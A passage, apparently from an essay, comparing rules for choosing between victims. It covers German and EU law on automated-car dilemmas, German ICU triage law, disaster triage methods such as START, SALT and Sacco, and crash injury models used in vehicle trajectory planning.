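These rules still appear to allow methods that lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example, a car must either swerve into a wall, which gives its occupant a one-half risk, or brake in a straight line toward two pedestrians, which gives each of them a one-third risk. German law forbids the manufacturer to weigh the pedestrians' ages or to count only the occupant's risk. If the software minimises the total risk, as under the Bayes principle, the car swerves. If it minimises the highest risk to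 any one person, the car goes straight. Neither method considers personal characteristics or favours the occupant, so both appear to be legal.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has similar bans and is also silent about offsetting.

| Issue | Ethics Commission (2017) | German Act and decree (2021–22) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
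| Weighing personal characteristics | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Reducing harm overall | Programming for fewer injuries may be justifiable | Required | Required: minimise risks to occupants and other road users |
| Offsetting lives | Prohibited, but no consensus about people already in danger | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Occupants and other people | Those creating the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Others' protection must not rank below occupants' | Others' protection must not rank below occupants' |

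Other authorities have been more cautious. In 2020, the European Commission's expert group declined to give a concrete solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically. As Hölzer describes them, its conditions for swerving concern the safety of the manoeuvre, not the identity of the people at risk. Arizona's 2021 law requires driverless vehicles to obey traffic laws and reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system fails, but it has no rule for choosing between victims.

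### What counts as a personal characteristic

The German Act bans weighting by personal characteristics without defining them, but a person's role in traffic, such as being a pedestrian, is probably not one. The Commission's examples, such as age and gender, stay with a person from one traffic situation to the next, whereas a pedestrian may be driving an hour later. The decree also distinguishes people inside the car from people outside it, and the EU regulation calls for cars to take the vulnerability of road users into account, which they can hardly do without detecting who is on foot. A wheelchair user is a harder case, because the wheelchair shows both how she moves through traffic and that she has a disability.

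Breaking a traffic rule is another borderline case. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* asks whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law may consider the difference. It doubts that obeying the law is a characteristic comparable to ethnicity, body size or age. A car can observe jaywalking without knowing anything else about the person. But a small child who runs into the road breaks the same rule as an adult who ignores a red light, and may not understand it. A car that always hit the rule-breaker would therefore penalise some people partly for their age.

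In Goodall's helmet example, the lack of a helmet could count for or against a cyclist, according to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023). She is more likely to be badly injured, which suggests that she needs more protection. But if cars steer away from cyclists without helmets, people have a reason to stop wearing them. The same work accepts the degree of danger as a factor in the choice but rejects age and gender. That distinction is difficult to maintain when age itself affects the danger.

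A child's height is part of her physical constitution, so the Commission's rule appears to exclude it, but it also affects where the front of the car would strike her. The Act forbids "weighting" based on such facts, which could mean that height and age must not influence the choice at all. A narrower reading would let a manufacturer use them to predict how badly someone would be injured, as long as the software treats equal injuries as equally bad.

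The two readings can lead a car to hit different people. Suppose it must hit either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old pedestrian at the same speed, and their risks of dying would be 10% and 30% respectively. Under the narrow reading, software that minimises expected deaths may use these predictions, so it hits the 20-year-old. It would do so in every such case, although nobody has decided that older lives are worth more. Under the broad reading, it has to use the same prediction for both pedestrians, say 20%, and needs some other way to choose.

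The narrow reading fits the Act's requirement to reduce harm. The broad reading is closer to the Commission's strict ban on any distinction by age, and is probably what most people would expect from a law against weighing personal characteristics. But a manufacturer could reasonably argue for the narrow reading by pointing to the word "weighting".

It is also unclear when the ban begins to apply. The Act refers to situations in which every option endangers human life. Strictly speaking, a car passing between a cyclist and a truck is in such a situation, because either side carries a small chance of a fatal collision. If the ban covers this, a car might not be allowed to leave extra room for a young child on a bicycle, the kind of caution the EU's expert group recommended. If the ban applies only when a crash is imminent, someone has to decide how probable the crash must be before the software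 stops using information about the child.

### Turning legal language into numbers

Planning software needs many such thresholds. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans* (2025), Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair apply German and EU law to three traffic scenarios and argue that these laws don't fit the way the software works. Legislators wrote them in abstract language for human readers, who can interpret a phrase to suit the situation. The software calculates with numbers, using incomplete and imprecise data about its surroundings and probabilistic predictions of what other people will do.

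Someone therefore has to translate each legal phrase into a quantity. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that so many translations are possible that the law does not meaningfully limit what the car does. If regulators don't do the translating, manufacturers have to, which leaves private companies making ethical decisions that affect public safety.

The Act gives human life the "highest priority", which could mean absolute priority or a very large but finite weight. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist, or move over and certainly scrape a parked car. If human life has absolute priority, the car must scrape the parked car. It would have to make choices like this all the time, because almost every manoeuvre carries some tiny risk to someone. If the weight is finite, the parked car matters more once the risk to the cyclist is small enough. At the US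 transport department's figure of $9.4 million per life, a car would take up to about a 0.05% risk of killing someone to avoid $5,000 of damage. Many people would find the first result absurd and the second offensive, and the Act does not say what weight to use.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) criticises the same laws from an engineer's point of view. Some provisions treat safety as absolute, for example by requiring cars to be able to comply with traffic rules. Others treat it as a matter of degree, by calling for the "best possible" safety or stating that some dangers to life are unavoidable. According to the review, parts of the German rules directly contradict each other, which creates legal uncertainty. Neither the German rules nor the EU regulation explicitly distinguishes between types of harm in its concept of safety.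 A manufacturer whose software has to compare a likely broken leg with a small chance of death must therefore decide for itself how much weight to give each.

Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable" care, which courts and technical standards gradually define. This works reasonably well for common accidents, which produce many cases, but less well for rare fatal dilemmas, where a court may not rule until years after the software is installed across a fleet. Learning systems add to the difficulty. Hölzer cites Sütfeld and colleagues on the need to define acceptable behaviour precisely before anyone can test such a system properly.

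Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, finds somewhat more guidance in the German Act. Because the Act requires cars to avoid and reduce harm, he infers that a car may consider swerving only if it can foresee the result well enough. That would rule out many reckless manoeuvres, but someone would also have to set a numerical threshold for "well enough".

The ban on personal characteristics is easier to translate into software than the rest of the Act, at least under the broad reading. If the planner is a separate program with a known list of inputs, its designers can leave age off the list without setting a weight or an exchange rate. This may help explain why legislators could agree on the ban more easily than on offsetting. To write the missing exchange rates into law, a parliament would have to state publicly how many serious injuries are as bad as one death.

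### The German law on intensive care

German law did specify what to measure in medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Constitutional Court about unequal access to scarce intensive care. In 2021 the Court ruled that the legislature must actively protect them, as the US Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025). The Court based this duty on the Basic Law's principle of equal treatment.

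Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It applied when life-sustaining intensive care was scarce at least partly because of a communicable disease. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival, and were not allowed to consider disability, age or frailty. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision.

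This criterion would have prevented hospitals from ranking patients by QALYs. A disabled patient would have had the same priority as anyone else who was equally likely to survive the present illness. But age and frailty can also reduce that likelihood, so a doctor who estimated it accurately would often give a frail patient a lower figure, even without treating frailty as a reason in itself.

Software that minimises expected deaths steers away from a frail 70-year-old pedestrian because she is more likely to die if the car hits her, whereas a doctor who compares chances of survival gives a 70-year-old patient lower priority because she is more likely to die even if she gets the bed. Both rules use a probability of survival, and neither assigns any value to youth or age. A law that bans weighting by age can therefore coexist with measurements that favour older people in traffic and younger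 people in hospital.

Section 5c also prohibited "ex-post triage", which means taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. Suppose the patient on the last ventilator has a 10% chance of survival and a new arrival has an 80% chance. Survival probability alone would favour moving the ventilator, but the statute prohibited this. Once treatment had begun, order of arrival therefore took precedence over the measurement. The effect resembles a ban on offsetting lives, since doctors could not sacrifice one patient for another even if fewer patients might survive as a result.

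Doctors and other medical workers challenged the statute, arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November, the Constitutional Court rejected the freedom of conscience claim because the complainants had described their intensive care work only in general terms, without pointing to specific decisions. It accepted the claim about occupational freedom. According to the Library of Congress, the Court held that this freedom includes a medical practitioner's right to choose the appropriate treatment, so the state needs a valid law to restrict that right.

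The Court struck down Section 5c because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The Basic Law leaves to the federal states whatever it doesn't assign to the federation, and the Court found no federal power that covered triage. Two of the eight judges dissented. Because the Court struck the statute down on this ground, it did not decide whether the content was constitutional, including the use of short-term survival as the sole criterion.

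The annulment is retroactive, so section 5c counts as never having been in force, but the duty to protect disabled patients remains. The Court mentioned two ways to fulfil it. The federal parliament could regulate contracts between doctors and patients through anti-discrimination law, an approach it expressly rejected when it passed section 5c. Alternatively, each state could enact its own version of the rule, as long as it met the requirements of the 2021 order. The states could word their rules differently. If they did, the choice between two patients competing for one bed could be decided differently in Munich and Hamburg, and a hospital group using the same triage software in both cities would have to configure it separately for each.

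## Sorting disaster casualties by vital signs

American ambulance crews chose between patients by physical measurement decades before the German parliament told hospital doctors to. Their most common method for disasters is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed in 1983, according to *START Adult Triage Algorithm*. A medic makes up to four checks on each casualty and stops once one determines the colour of the casualty's triage tag.

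1. The medic calls on everyone who can walk to move to a meeting point. Those who do get a green tag (minor injuries).
2. The medic checks whether each remaining casualty is breathing and, if not, repositions the head to open the airway. A casualty who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag (dead), and one who starts breathing gets a red tag (immediate). Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute also gets a red tag.
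3. The medic feels for a pulse at the wrist. Anyone without one gets a red tag.
4. The medic gives a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Anyone who can't obey gets a red tag, and everyone else gets a yellow one (delayed).

Red-tagged casualties go to hospital first, followed by yellow and then green. The original version of the method used capillary refill instead of the pulse. The medic pressed on a fingertip, and the casualty got a red tag if the colour took more than two seconds to return. A 1996 revision switched to the wrist pulse, which is more reliable in the cold and detectable in the dark.

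Suppose a gunman opens fire in a railway station, and a medic reaches three of the wounded.

| Casualty | Walks | Breaths per minute | Pulse at the wrist | Obeys commands | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a wounded hand | Yes | 18 | 90 | Yes | Green |
| Conscious woman | No | 8 | 50 | Yes | Yellow |
| Unconscious man | No | 6 | 38 | No | Red |

The man with the wounded hand walks to the meeting point, so the medic tags him green without taking his pulse. The woman can't stand, but she passes the other three checks. The unconscious man also passes the breathing and pulse checks, and the medic tags him red only because he doesn't respond to the command.

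The medic doesn't consider how old the casualties are, what they do for a living or how they were hurt. If the unconscious man turned out to be the gunman, he would still leave for hospital before the woman he had shot. START also leaves out where the bullet went in, how likely the casualty is to survive and how many ambulances are on the way. The man with the wounded hand would get a green tag even if he were bleeding internally.

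START is for adults, so age does matter in one way. For children aged one to eight, many services use a variant called JumpSTART, in which a child gets a red tag for taking fewer than 15 or more than 45 breaths a minute. A child who isn't breathing but has a pulse also gets five rescue breaths before the medic gives up, whereas an adult in that state gets a black tag. Another system, the Pediatric Triage Tape, uses the child's length, a physical proxy for age, to select the right limits. The designers needed age to interpret the measurements correctly, not to decide whose life matters more.

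### When priority depends on the number of ambulances

Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Mass Casualty Triage*, reviewed nine triage systems, including START, and concluded that nobody had properly validated any of them. They combined the best parts into a proposed national guideline called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). Sacramento County Emergency Medical Services' *SALT* (2024) describes a version that took effect in May 2026 as the county's preferred method.

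SALT begins with two shouted commands, to walk and to wave. Medics then go first to people who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, next to those who can wave, and last to those who can walk. Deaf people and very young children may fail to follow the commands and so receive attention too early, which Lerner and colleagues accept as a tolerable error. Before assigning a tag, the medic carries out any quick treatment that could save a life, such as stopping heavy bleeding. A casualty who isn't breathing after that is dead. For the rest, the medic asks four questions:

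- Does the person obey commands or make purposeful movements?
- Is there a pulse in the wrist or another limb?
- Is the person free of respiratory distress?
- Is any major bleeding under control?

If all the answers are yes, the person gets a green tag if their injuries are minor and a yellow tag if not. If any answer is no, the medic must judge whether the person is likely to survive given current resources. The person gets a red tag if so, and otherwise a gray tag for "expectant", which means the medic expects them to die and will return when there are enough resources for resuscitation or comfort care.

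So a patient with the same breathing, pulse and responses can get a different tag depending on how many ambulances are available. Lerner and colleagues point out that 30 victims and 4 ambulances are a different problem from 30 victims and 16 ambulances. With 16, the unconscious man in the station probably gets a red tag and leaves early, but with 4, he may get a gray tag and wait while the conscious woman leaves.

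The protocol doesn't define "likely" with a number, so two careful medics could tag him differently. The judgment is also hard to make about someone who is still breathing. In Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, a responder, Juntunen, recalls leaving such a patient for one the crew had the resources to help. Lerner and colleagues allow an inexperienced responder to skip the category and tag the patient red until someone more senior arrives. That is humane, but it makes the order of treatment depend partly on which responder arrives first.

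### Maximizing expected survivors

The Sacco Triage Method replaces this judgment with arithmetic. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) describes a version for soldiers. The medic gives each casualty up to four points each for breathing, pulse and best response, for a total between 0 and 12.

| Points | Breaths per minute | Pulse | Best response |
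|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | 1–9 | 1–40 | Limbs stiffen when the medic causes pain |
| 2 | 36 or more | 41–60 | Pulls away from pain |
| 3 | 25–35 | 121 or more | Reaches for the source of pain |
| 4 | 10–24 | 61–120 | Obeys commands |

In the station, the man with the wounded hand scores 12 and the conscious woman scores 7 (1 + 2 + 4). If the unconscious man's arms stiffen when the medic pinches him, he scores 3.

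To estimate each casualty's chance of survival, Navin and colleagues fitted a curve to the records of trauma patients in Pennsylvania. For gunshot wounds assessed at the scene, the probability of survival is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w = −4.70 + 0.70 × score. That gives about 97% for a score of 12, 54% for a score of 7 and 7% for a score of 3.

The method also requires estimates of how fast patients get worse, but no registry records what happens to untreated patients. The developers therefore asked 11 people with experience of trauma care, including surgeons, nurses and paramedics, to estimate how each score would change every half-hour. The experts revised their estimates after seeing each other's anonymous answers, and the developers took the median. By their estimates, a gunshot victim with a score of 7 falls to 5 in half an hour, and one with a score of 3 falls to 2.

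With these estimates, choosing an order becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that a laptop solves in seconds. Let V(s,t) be the number of casualties with starting score s who leave in period t, and let P(s,t) be their chance of survival if they leave then. The software chooses the values of V that maximize

Σ P(s,t) × V(s,t), summed over all scores and periods,

subject to two limits. The number leaving in any period can't exceed the places available in ambulances, and the number leaving with any score can't exceed the number of casualties who have it.

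Suppose one ambulance with room for one patient is at the station and the next will come in half an hour. Ignoring travel time, the two possible orders for the badly hurt casualties are:

| Who leaves first | Woman's chance | Unconscious man's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious woman | 0.54 | 0.036 | 0.576 |
| Unconscious man | 0.23 | 0.069 | 0.299 |

The software sends the woman first, although the unconscious man is more badly hurt. It also puts her ahead of the man with the wounded hand, who has the best odds of survival but can wait for hours without getting worse. START would send the unconscious man first because his tag is red and hers is yellow. If the estimates are right, START's order would lead to about 28 more deaths than the software's over a hundred such shootings.

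The evacuation order depends on the expected delay as well as the injury. HMP Global Learning Network's *A Disaster Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster*, an article promoting the method, includes a sample card for medics who can't access the software. If clearing the scene will take an hour or less, casualties with a score of 4 leave first and those with a score of 8 leave near the end. If it will take three hours or more, the order begins 6, 7, 8, and casualties with a score of 4 go seventh. People with a score of 8 hardly deteriorate in the first hour but can deteriorate a lot after that.

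Navin and colleagues also compared the method with START in computer simulations. One simulation had 60 gunshot victims, ten at each of the scores 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and enough vehicles to move 20 of them every half-hour. The Sacco order produced 17.0 expected survivors, while START produced between 10.5 and 12.2, depending on the order in which victims within each colour were moved. When the vehicles could move only six victims every half-hour, Sacco produced 11.2 expected survivors and START between 0.8 and 4.3.

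The simulations probably overstate these gains, because they assume that casualties with scores of 6, 7 and 8 have yellow tags. Someone with a yellow tag obeys commands, which is worth four points, so she can score as low as 6 or 7 only if she is breathing fewer than ten times a minute. It must be unusual to breathe that slowly and still obey commands. START would give such a casualty a yellow tag only because it has no lower limit on breathing rate. The British Triage Sieve has a lower limit of ten breaths a minute, and would put the woman in the station in the top category along with the unconscious man. Her medic would then have no instruction about which of them to take first, and might choose correctly.

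Lerner and colleagues also question the developers' earlier tests because the same experts built the method and validated it. In addition, the patients in the registry had been hurt in ordinary accidents and assaults. In a real disaster, blocked roads and overwhelmed hospitals could reduce everyone's chances of survival or change which patients are most likely to survive.

### Urgency or survivors

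Both methods are meant to save as many people as possible. According to Navin and colleagues, START's goal is "the greatest good for the greatest number", which they consider impossible to measure. Waddell, a proponent of the Sacco method quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, makes the same complaint and presents the number of survivors as a goal that anyone can define and measure. In practice, START sends the people in the most immediate danger first, however poor their chances. This rarely conflicts with saving the most people when there are plenty of ambulances, because the other patients follow soon afterwards, but it does when the wait is long enough to kill some of them.

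Part of the disagreement is about how to measure urgency. A red tag shows how ill someone is now, not how much harm a delay would do. A half-hour delay lowers the conscious woman's chance of survival by 31 percentage points and the unconscious man's by about 3. If urgency means how much waiting would harm a patient, she is more urgent than he is, and START measures the wrong thing.

Someone might still want to send the unconscious man first because he is worse off. His chance of survival is 7% at best, and it seems harsh to halve it for someone who is already more likely to live. Better measurements wouldn't resolve this moral disagreement. The case for sending the woman first resembles the German Ethics Commission's case for programming cars to reduce injuries, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A person equally likely to be either casualty has a 29% chance of survival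 under the Sacco order, against 15% if the unconscious man goes first. That seems a good enough reason to adopt the order as a public rule, if the estimates are roughly right.

In this example, the experts' estimates don't have to be very accurate. The woman's loss from waiting is about nine times the man's, so the experts could have overstated her decline several times over without changing the order. Many comparisons will be closer, and for casualties with adjacent scores, the order may depend on small differences between guesses. A medic who follows that order is relying on more precision than the evidence supports.

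Maximizing survivors also creates pressure to use personal characteristics. The score doesn't include age, but Navin and colleagues fitted their survival curves to patients selected to match the ages of American soldiers killed in Iraq, most of whom were under 30. A 70-year-old with a score of 7 probably has a lower chance of survival than the curve implies. The developers have also adapted the method to account for age, which makes sense if the only goal is to save as many people as possible. Age would be much less useful in a rule based only on urgency.

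### How often the tags are right

The best-known test of START followed a train crash in Placentia, California, on 23 April 2002, when a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on with a freight train. *Does START triage work?* (Kahn, Schultz, Miller and colleagues, 2009) traced 148 of the victims through 14 hospitals and compared their tags with what happened to them. It counted red as the correct tag for patients who met any of a list of criteria within six hours, such as receiving a blood transfusion or help with breathing. Yellow was correct for anyone else who stayed in hospital for at least a day, and green for the rest.

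By this standard, only 66 of the 148 tags (44.6%) were correct. Medics had put 79 people in too urgent a category (over-triage) and 3 in one that was not urgent enough (under-triage). The 22 people with red tags reached hospital at a median of 1.3 hours after the crash, about an hour before the others, but only 2 of them needed immediate care. Of the other 20, 14 should have been tagged yellow and 6 green.

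START identified both patients who needed immediate care, but with only two cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. One of the two died on arrival and the other about six weeks later. No one else in the group is known to have died within a month of the crash, so the study tested how well medics classify people, not whether sending the most urgent patients first saves the most lives.

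The medics were also unusually lucky that many of the crews were already in place for a county disaster drill due to start nearby an hour later. Even so, seven people recorded as walking at the scene had yellow or red tags, contrary to START's first step. Kahn and colleagues could not determine how many of the other errors came from the method and how many from the people using it.

Other tests produced quite different errors. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* reports that Bhalla and colleagues applied START to 100 trauma patients in 2015 and found much more under-triage than over-triage. In *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, a 2026 field exercise, British ambulance, police and fire crews sorted 37 simulated casualties with a very short method. The longer Major Incident Triage Tool, used for comparison, did about as well (79.3% correct). *A novel laypeople mass-casualty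 assessment algorithm*, also from 2026, tested two professional methods, mSTaRT and PRIOR, on 2,000 patients.

| Test | Method | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crash, Kahn and colleagues | START | 44.6% | 53.4% | 2.0% |
| Trauma patients, Bhalla and colleagues | START | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Field exercise, *The Ten Second Triage Tool* | Ten Second Triage | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
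| 2,000 patients, *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* | mSTaRT | 74.9% | 15.3% | 9.8% |
| The same 2,000 patients | PRIOR | 70.7% | 23.8% | 5.5% |

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each study defined a correct decision differently. Bhalla and colleagues counted patients as red if they needed an intervention within 12 hours, a broader definition than the one used for the train crash, so they found more people whom START had missed. In a randomized trial from 2025, *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms*, a patient was "immediate" if a computer model of the heart, lungs and brain predicted death within an hour. The 67 participants correctly sorted an average of 17.1 of the 30 virtual patients using the Sieve and 15.5 using SwissPre. Lerner and colleagues had already noted in 2008 that medicine has no agreed measure of a correct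 triage decision.

The comparison of mSTaRT and PRIOR is more informative, since both were applied to the same patients. PRIOR leaves fewer seriously hurt people waiting (under-triage) but sends more people with minor injuries ahead of them (over-triage). Both errors can do harm. Lerner and colleagues cite a review by Frykberg, who found that outcomes in mass-casualty events got worse almost in proportion to over-triage. People with unnecessary red tags occupy the ambulances and surgeons that someone else needs. Which method is better depends on how short of ambulances and surgeons the region is.

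START seems to lose little accuracy by leaving out age. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a study of 530,695 trauma patients that tested how well START predicted who would die. In pairs where one patient died and the other survived, START gave the one who died the more urgent tag 84.6% of the time, counting ties as half. Changing the tags of green patients over 75 to yellow raised this to 85.8%.

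### From medics to machines

Medics accept rules this crude largely because they have no time for anything better. Lerner and colleagues report that START takes about 30 seconds per casualty and the Sacco score about 45. A single medic would therefore need 27 minutes to tag 54 casualties with START, or about 40 with the Sacco score. The Seattle dialysis committee could read about a candidate's church activities, but a medic on a station platform can't, and wouldn't want to defend a choice based on them. A written rule also lets a police officer and a paramedic who have never met work from the same tags.

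Responders tag casualties less consistently than the written rules suggest. HMP Global Learning Network's *Triage is Broken* describes tabletop exercises in six Pennsylvania regions in which responders tagged the same victims very differently. The article comes from promoters of the Sacco method, but Navin and colleagues found something similar in military records. Among casualties with a perfect score of 12, medics tagged 28% minimal, 25% delayed and 22% immediate, and left the rest untagged. Some of these tags may have been sensible, since a soldier can have a dangerous wound despite normal vital signs.

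A machine could apply the thresholds the same way every time if it can take the measurements. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tested this in its Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots search a simulated disaster for actors playing casualties. In the 2025 round, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams earned points for each injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong answers. The team DART led with 728 points and RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, had 630, while one team scored zero. RoboScout won the 2026 final and its $1.5 million prize with custom drones and three robot dogs. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scene as an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties, some in cars, basements and collapsed buildings and others wandering about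 asking for help.

DARPA's competition mostly rewards finding and examining people. DARPA designed one part of the final to score how well the machines locate casualties, assess them quickly, evaluate their injuries and measure vital signs, and another to score how well they work with medics. A system could do all of this well and still recommend an order of treatment that leads to avoidable deaths. Robots also miss things that medics look for. One participant in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* says a medic will often roll a casualty over to check the back for blood, which the robots don't do. For now, the aim is to advise medics and leave them in control.

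Some features of field triage would transfer well to software. The inputs are few, the thresholds are public, and anyone can run a made-up casualty through the rule and check the answer. Software might even improve reassessment. Lerner and colleagues want medics to reassess casualties as their condition and the available resources change, but a busy medic may not get back to a casualty tagged yellow for an hour. A sensor on the patient's wrist could sound an alarm within seconds if the patient got worse. Its readings could also be used to update the Sacco score, which normally stays fixed after the first assessment because the software already assumes a typical decline.

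The medic's freedom to override the rule is harder to reproduce. A medic who sees that the conscious woman is turning blue can send her first, whatever her tag says. But overrides can also do harm. HMP Global Learning Network's article on the Sacco method says that departures from the plan, such as when parents insist on travelling with their child, reduce the expected number of survivors. All seven walking passengers whom medics tagged yellow or red at the train crash turned out to have minor injuries. If the medics overrode the rule deliberately and not by mistake, they would have done better to follow it.

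An automated car can't rely on reassessment or an override once it has begun to swerve. Its software also has to predict injuries, while the medic measures people who are already hurt.

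## Choosing a collision by speed, mass and expected injury

The simplest prediction uses a car's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is the car's mass and v its speed. A small car that weighs 1,407 kg with two people in it carries about 211 kilojoules (kJ) at 17.32 metres per second (62 km/h). Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, which is a good reason to brake hard. But kinetic energy does not help decide where to steer, because the car carries the same 211 kJ whether it is about to hit a wall or a person.

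A designer might instead count the energy that the crash dissipates, mostly by bending metal and breaking bones. A car that hits a solid wall and stops dissipates all 211 kJ. A car that hits a stationary pedestrian weighing 75 kg hardly slows down. If the two move on together after the impact (a perfectly inelastic collision), the energy dissipated is

½ × (1407 × 75)/(1407 + 75) × 17.32² ≈ 10,700 joules, or about 11 kJ.

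A car following a rule to minimise dissipated energy would therefore hit the pedestrian. It would also hit ten pedestrians, or a hundred, because a car that keeps moving always dissipates less energy than one that stops completely.

The rule is flawed because it equates damage to metal with injury to people. Engineers design the front of a car to crumple so that the people behind it absorb less of the blow. Delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, is a better guide to how badly its occupants are hurt, and one can calculate the same change for a pedestrian.

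| | Car hits the wall | Car hits one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Car's energy just before impact | 211 kJ | 211 kJ |
| Energy dissipated | 211 kJ | 11 kJ |
| Occupants' change in velocity | 17.3 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| Pedestrian's change in velocity | 0 | 16.4 m/s |

Even the changes in velocity slightly favour hitting the pedestrian, since 16.4 is less than 17.3. But this comparison doesn't account for the seat belts, airbags and crumple zone, which let the occupants slow down over more than half a metre. To choose sensibly, the software needs an injury model, a formula that estimates from physical quantities how badly each person will be hurt.

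### Crushed metal against impact speed

The British engineers James Pickering and Keith Burnham built an "ethical steering control system" around such a model. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, they simulate a car travelling at 20 m/s when a wall appears 10 metres ahead. The car can brake and hit the wall, or brake and steer into a group of pedestrians. Either way, braking slows it to 17.32 m/s before impact.

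The system uses impact speed as the physical proxy for injury to pedestrians, and the depth to which the wall crushes the front of the car as the proxy for injury to occupants. It predicts this depth by treating the car as a mass on a spring. If all the car's energy goes into compressing the spring, the depth is v√(m/k), where v is the car's speed, m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. Pickering and Burnham estimated k from a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris hitting a barrier at 35 mph. The spring model is crude, but it came within 4% of the detailed model's crush depth and is simple enough for a car to calculate before a crash. At 17.32 m/s, it predicts a depth of 0.687 metres. The crumple zone is only 0.59 metres long, so the crash would start to push in the passenger compartment.

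The system then compares 0.687 metres of crushed car with a pedestrian hit at 17.32 m/s by putting both on a scale with five severity levels. Level n has a weight of (n!)², where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Level | Crush depth | Impact speed with pedestrian | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 m | 6.7 m/s | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 m | 11.2 m/s | 4 |
| 3 | 0.58 m | 15.6 m/s | 36 |
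| 4 | 0.73 m | 20.1 m/s | 576 |
| 5 | 0.89 m | 24.6 m/s | 14,400 |

The designers made the weights rise this steeply so that the car would avoid the worst crashes, not to match injury data. A crash between two levels is scored by interpolating between their weights. An impact at 17.32 m/s is about 37% of the way from level 3 to level 4, so each pedestrian adds 0.6255 × 36 + 0.3745 × 576, or about 238. The system multiplies this by the number of people and picks the option with the lower total. It assumes that everyone has equal value to society and uses a fixed age for pedestrians, so it needs to know how many people are involved but not who they are. An empty car always hits the wall, because that option scores zero.

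With two occupants and two pedestrians, the published costs are 390.2 for the wall and 476.4 for the pedestrians, so the car hits the wall. But the first figure contains a mistake. A crush depth of 0.687 metres is about 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4. The paper correctly assigns 0.2946 of the crash to level 3 and 0.7054 to level 4, but one gets 390.2 only by swapping these two numbers. A recalculation with the paper's own formula gives

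2 × (0.2946 × 36 + 0.7054 × 576) ≈ 834.

The wall therefore has a much higher cost, so the car steers into the two pedestrians. It would also steer into three, at a cost of about 715, and would choose the wall only if there were four. The published cost for a single occupant at this speed seems to contain the same mistake (264, where the formula gives about 348), but correcting it changes none of the car's choices.

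The corrected figure also fits a pattern in the results for lower speeds, which don't contain the mistake.

| Speed before braking | Cost of the wall, two occupants | Cost per pedestrian | Most pedestrians the car would hit to avoid the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 1.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 16 m/s | 38.0 | 13.4 | 2 |
| 20 m/s | 834 (recalculated) | 238 | 3 |

According to the paper's text, a car with two occupants chooses the wall at all three speeds whenever there is more than one pedestrian. Its figures contradict this at 16 m/s, where the car would choose the lower score of 26.8 for hitting two pedestrians over 38.0 for hitting the wall.

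The arithmetic is easy to correct, but the result is then implausible as a prediction of injury. In a British sample of 108 crashes that Pickering and Burnham cite, half of the pedestrians hit at more than 60 km/h died and the other half were severely injured. The car's occupants have seat belts and their crash is only slightly faster than the 35 mph test, yet the system rates each of them as worse off than a pedestrian. It does so because the designers aligned the two scales at level 3, which treats a crash that just uses up the crumple zone as equal to hitting a pedestrian at 15.6 m/s. They call this alignment crucial but offer no data comparing the two groups' injuries. If they had matched the same crush depth to a lower pedestrian speed, the car might have chosen the wall.

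### From injury to risk

A group at the Technical University of Munich put everyone on a single injury scale and added the probability of a collision. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp describe a planner that works in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. It repeats four steps ten times a second:

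1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds.
2. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to the car's occupants and to each other road user.
3. If some trajectories stay within a maximum acceptable risk, it discards the rest.
4. It scores the remaining trajectories with a cost function and follows the cheapest.

Risk is again probability times harm. A neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment, as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position. The planner calculates the probability of a collision as the share of that distribution that falls in the space the car will occupy.

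The harm depends on delta-v. When A and B collide, the change in A's velocity is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

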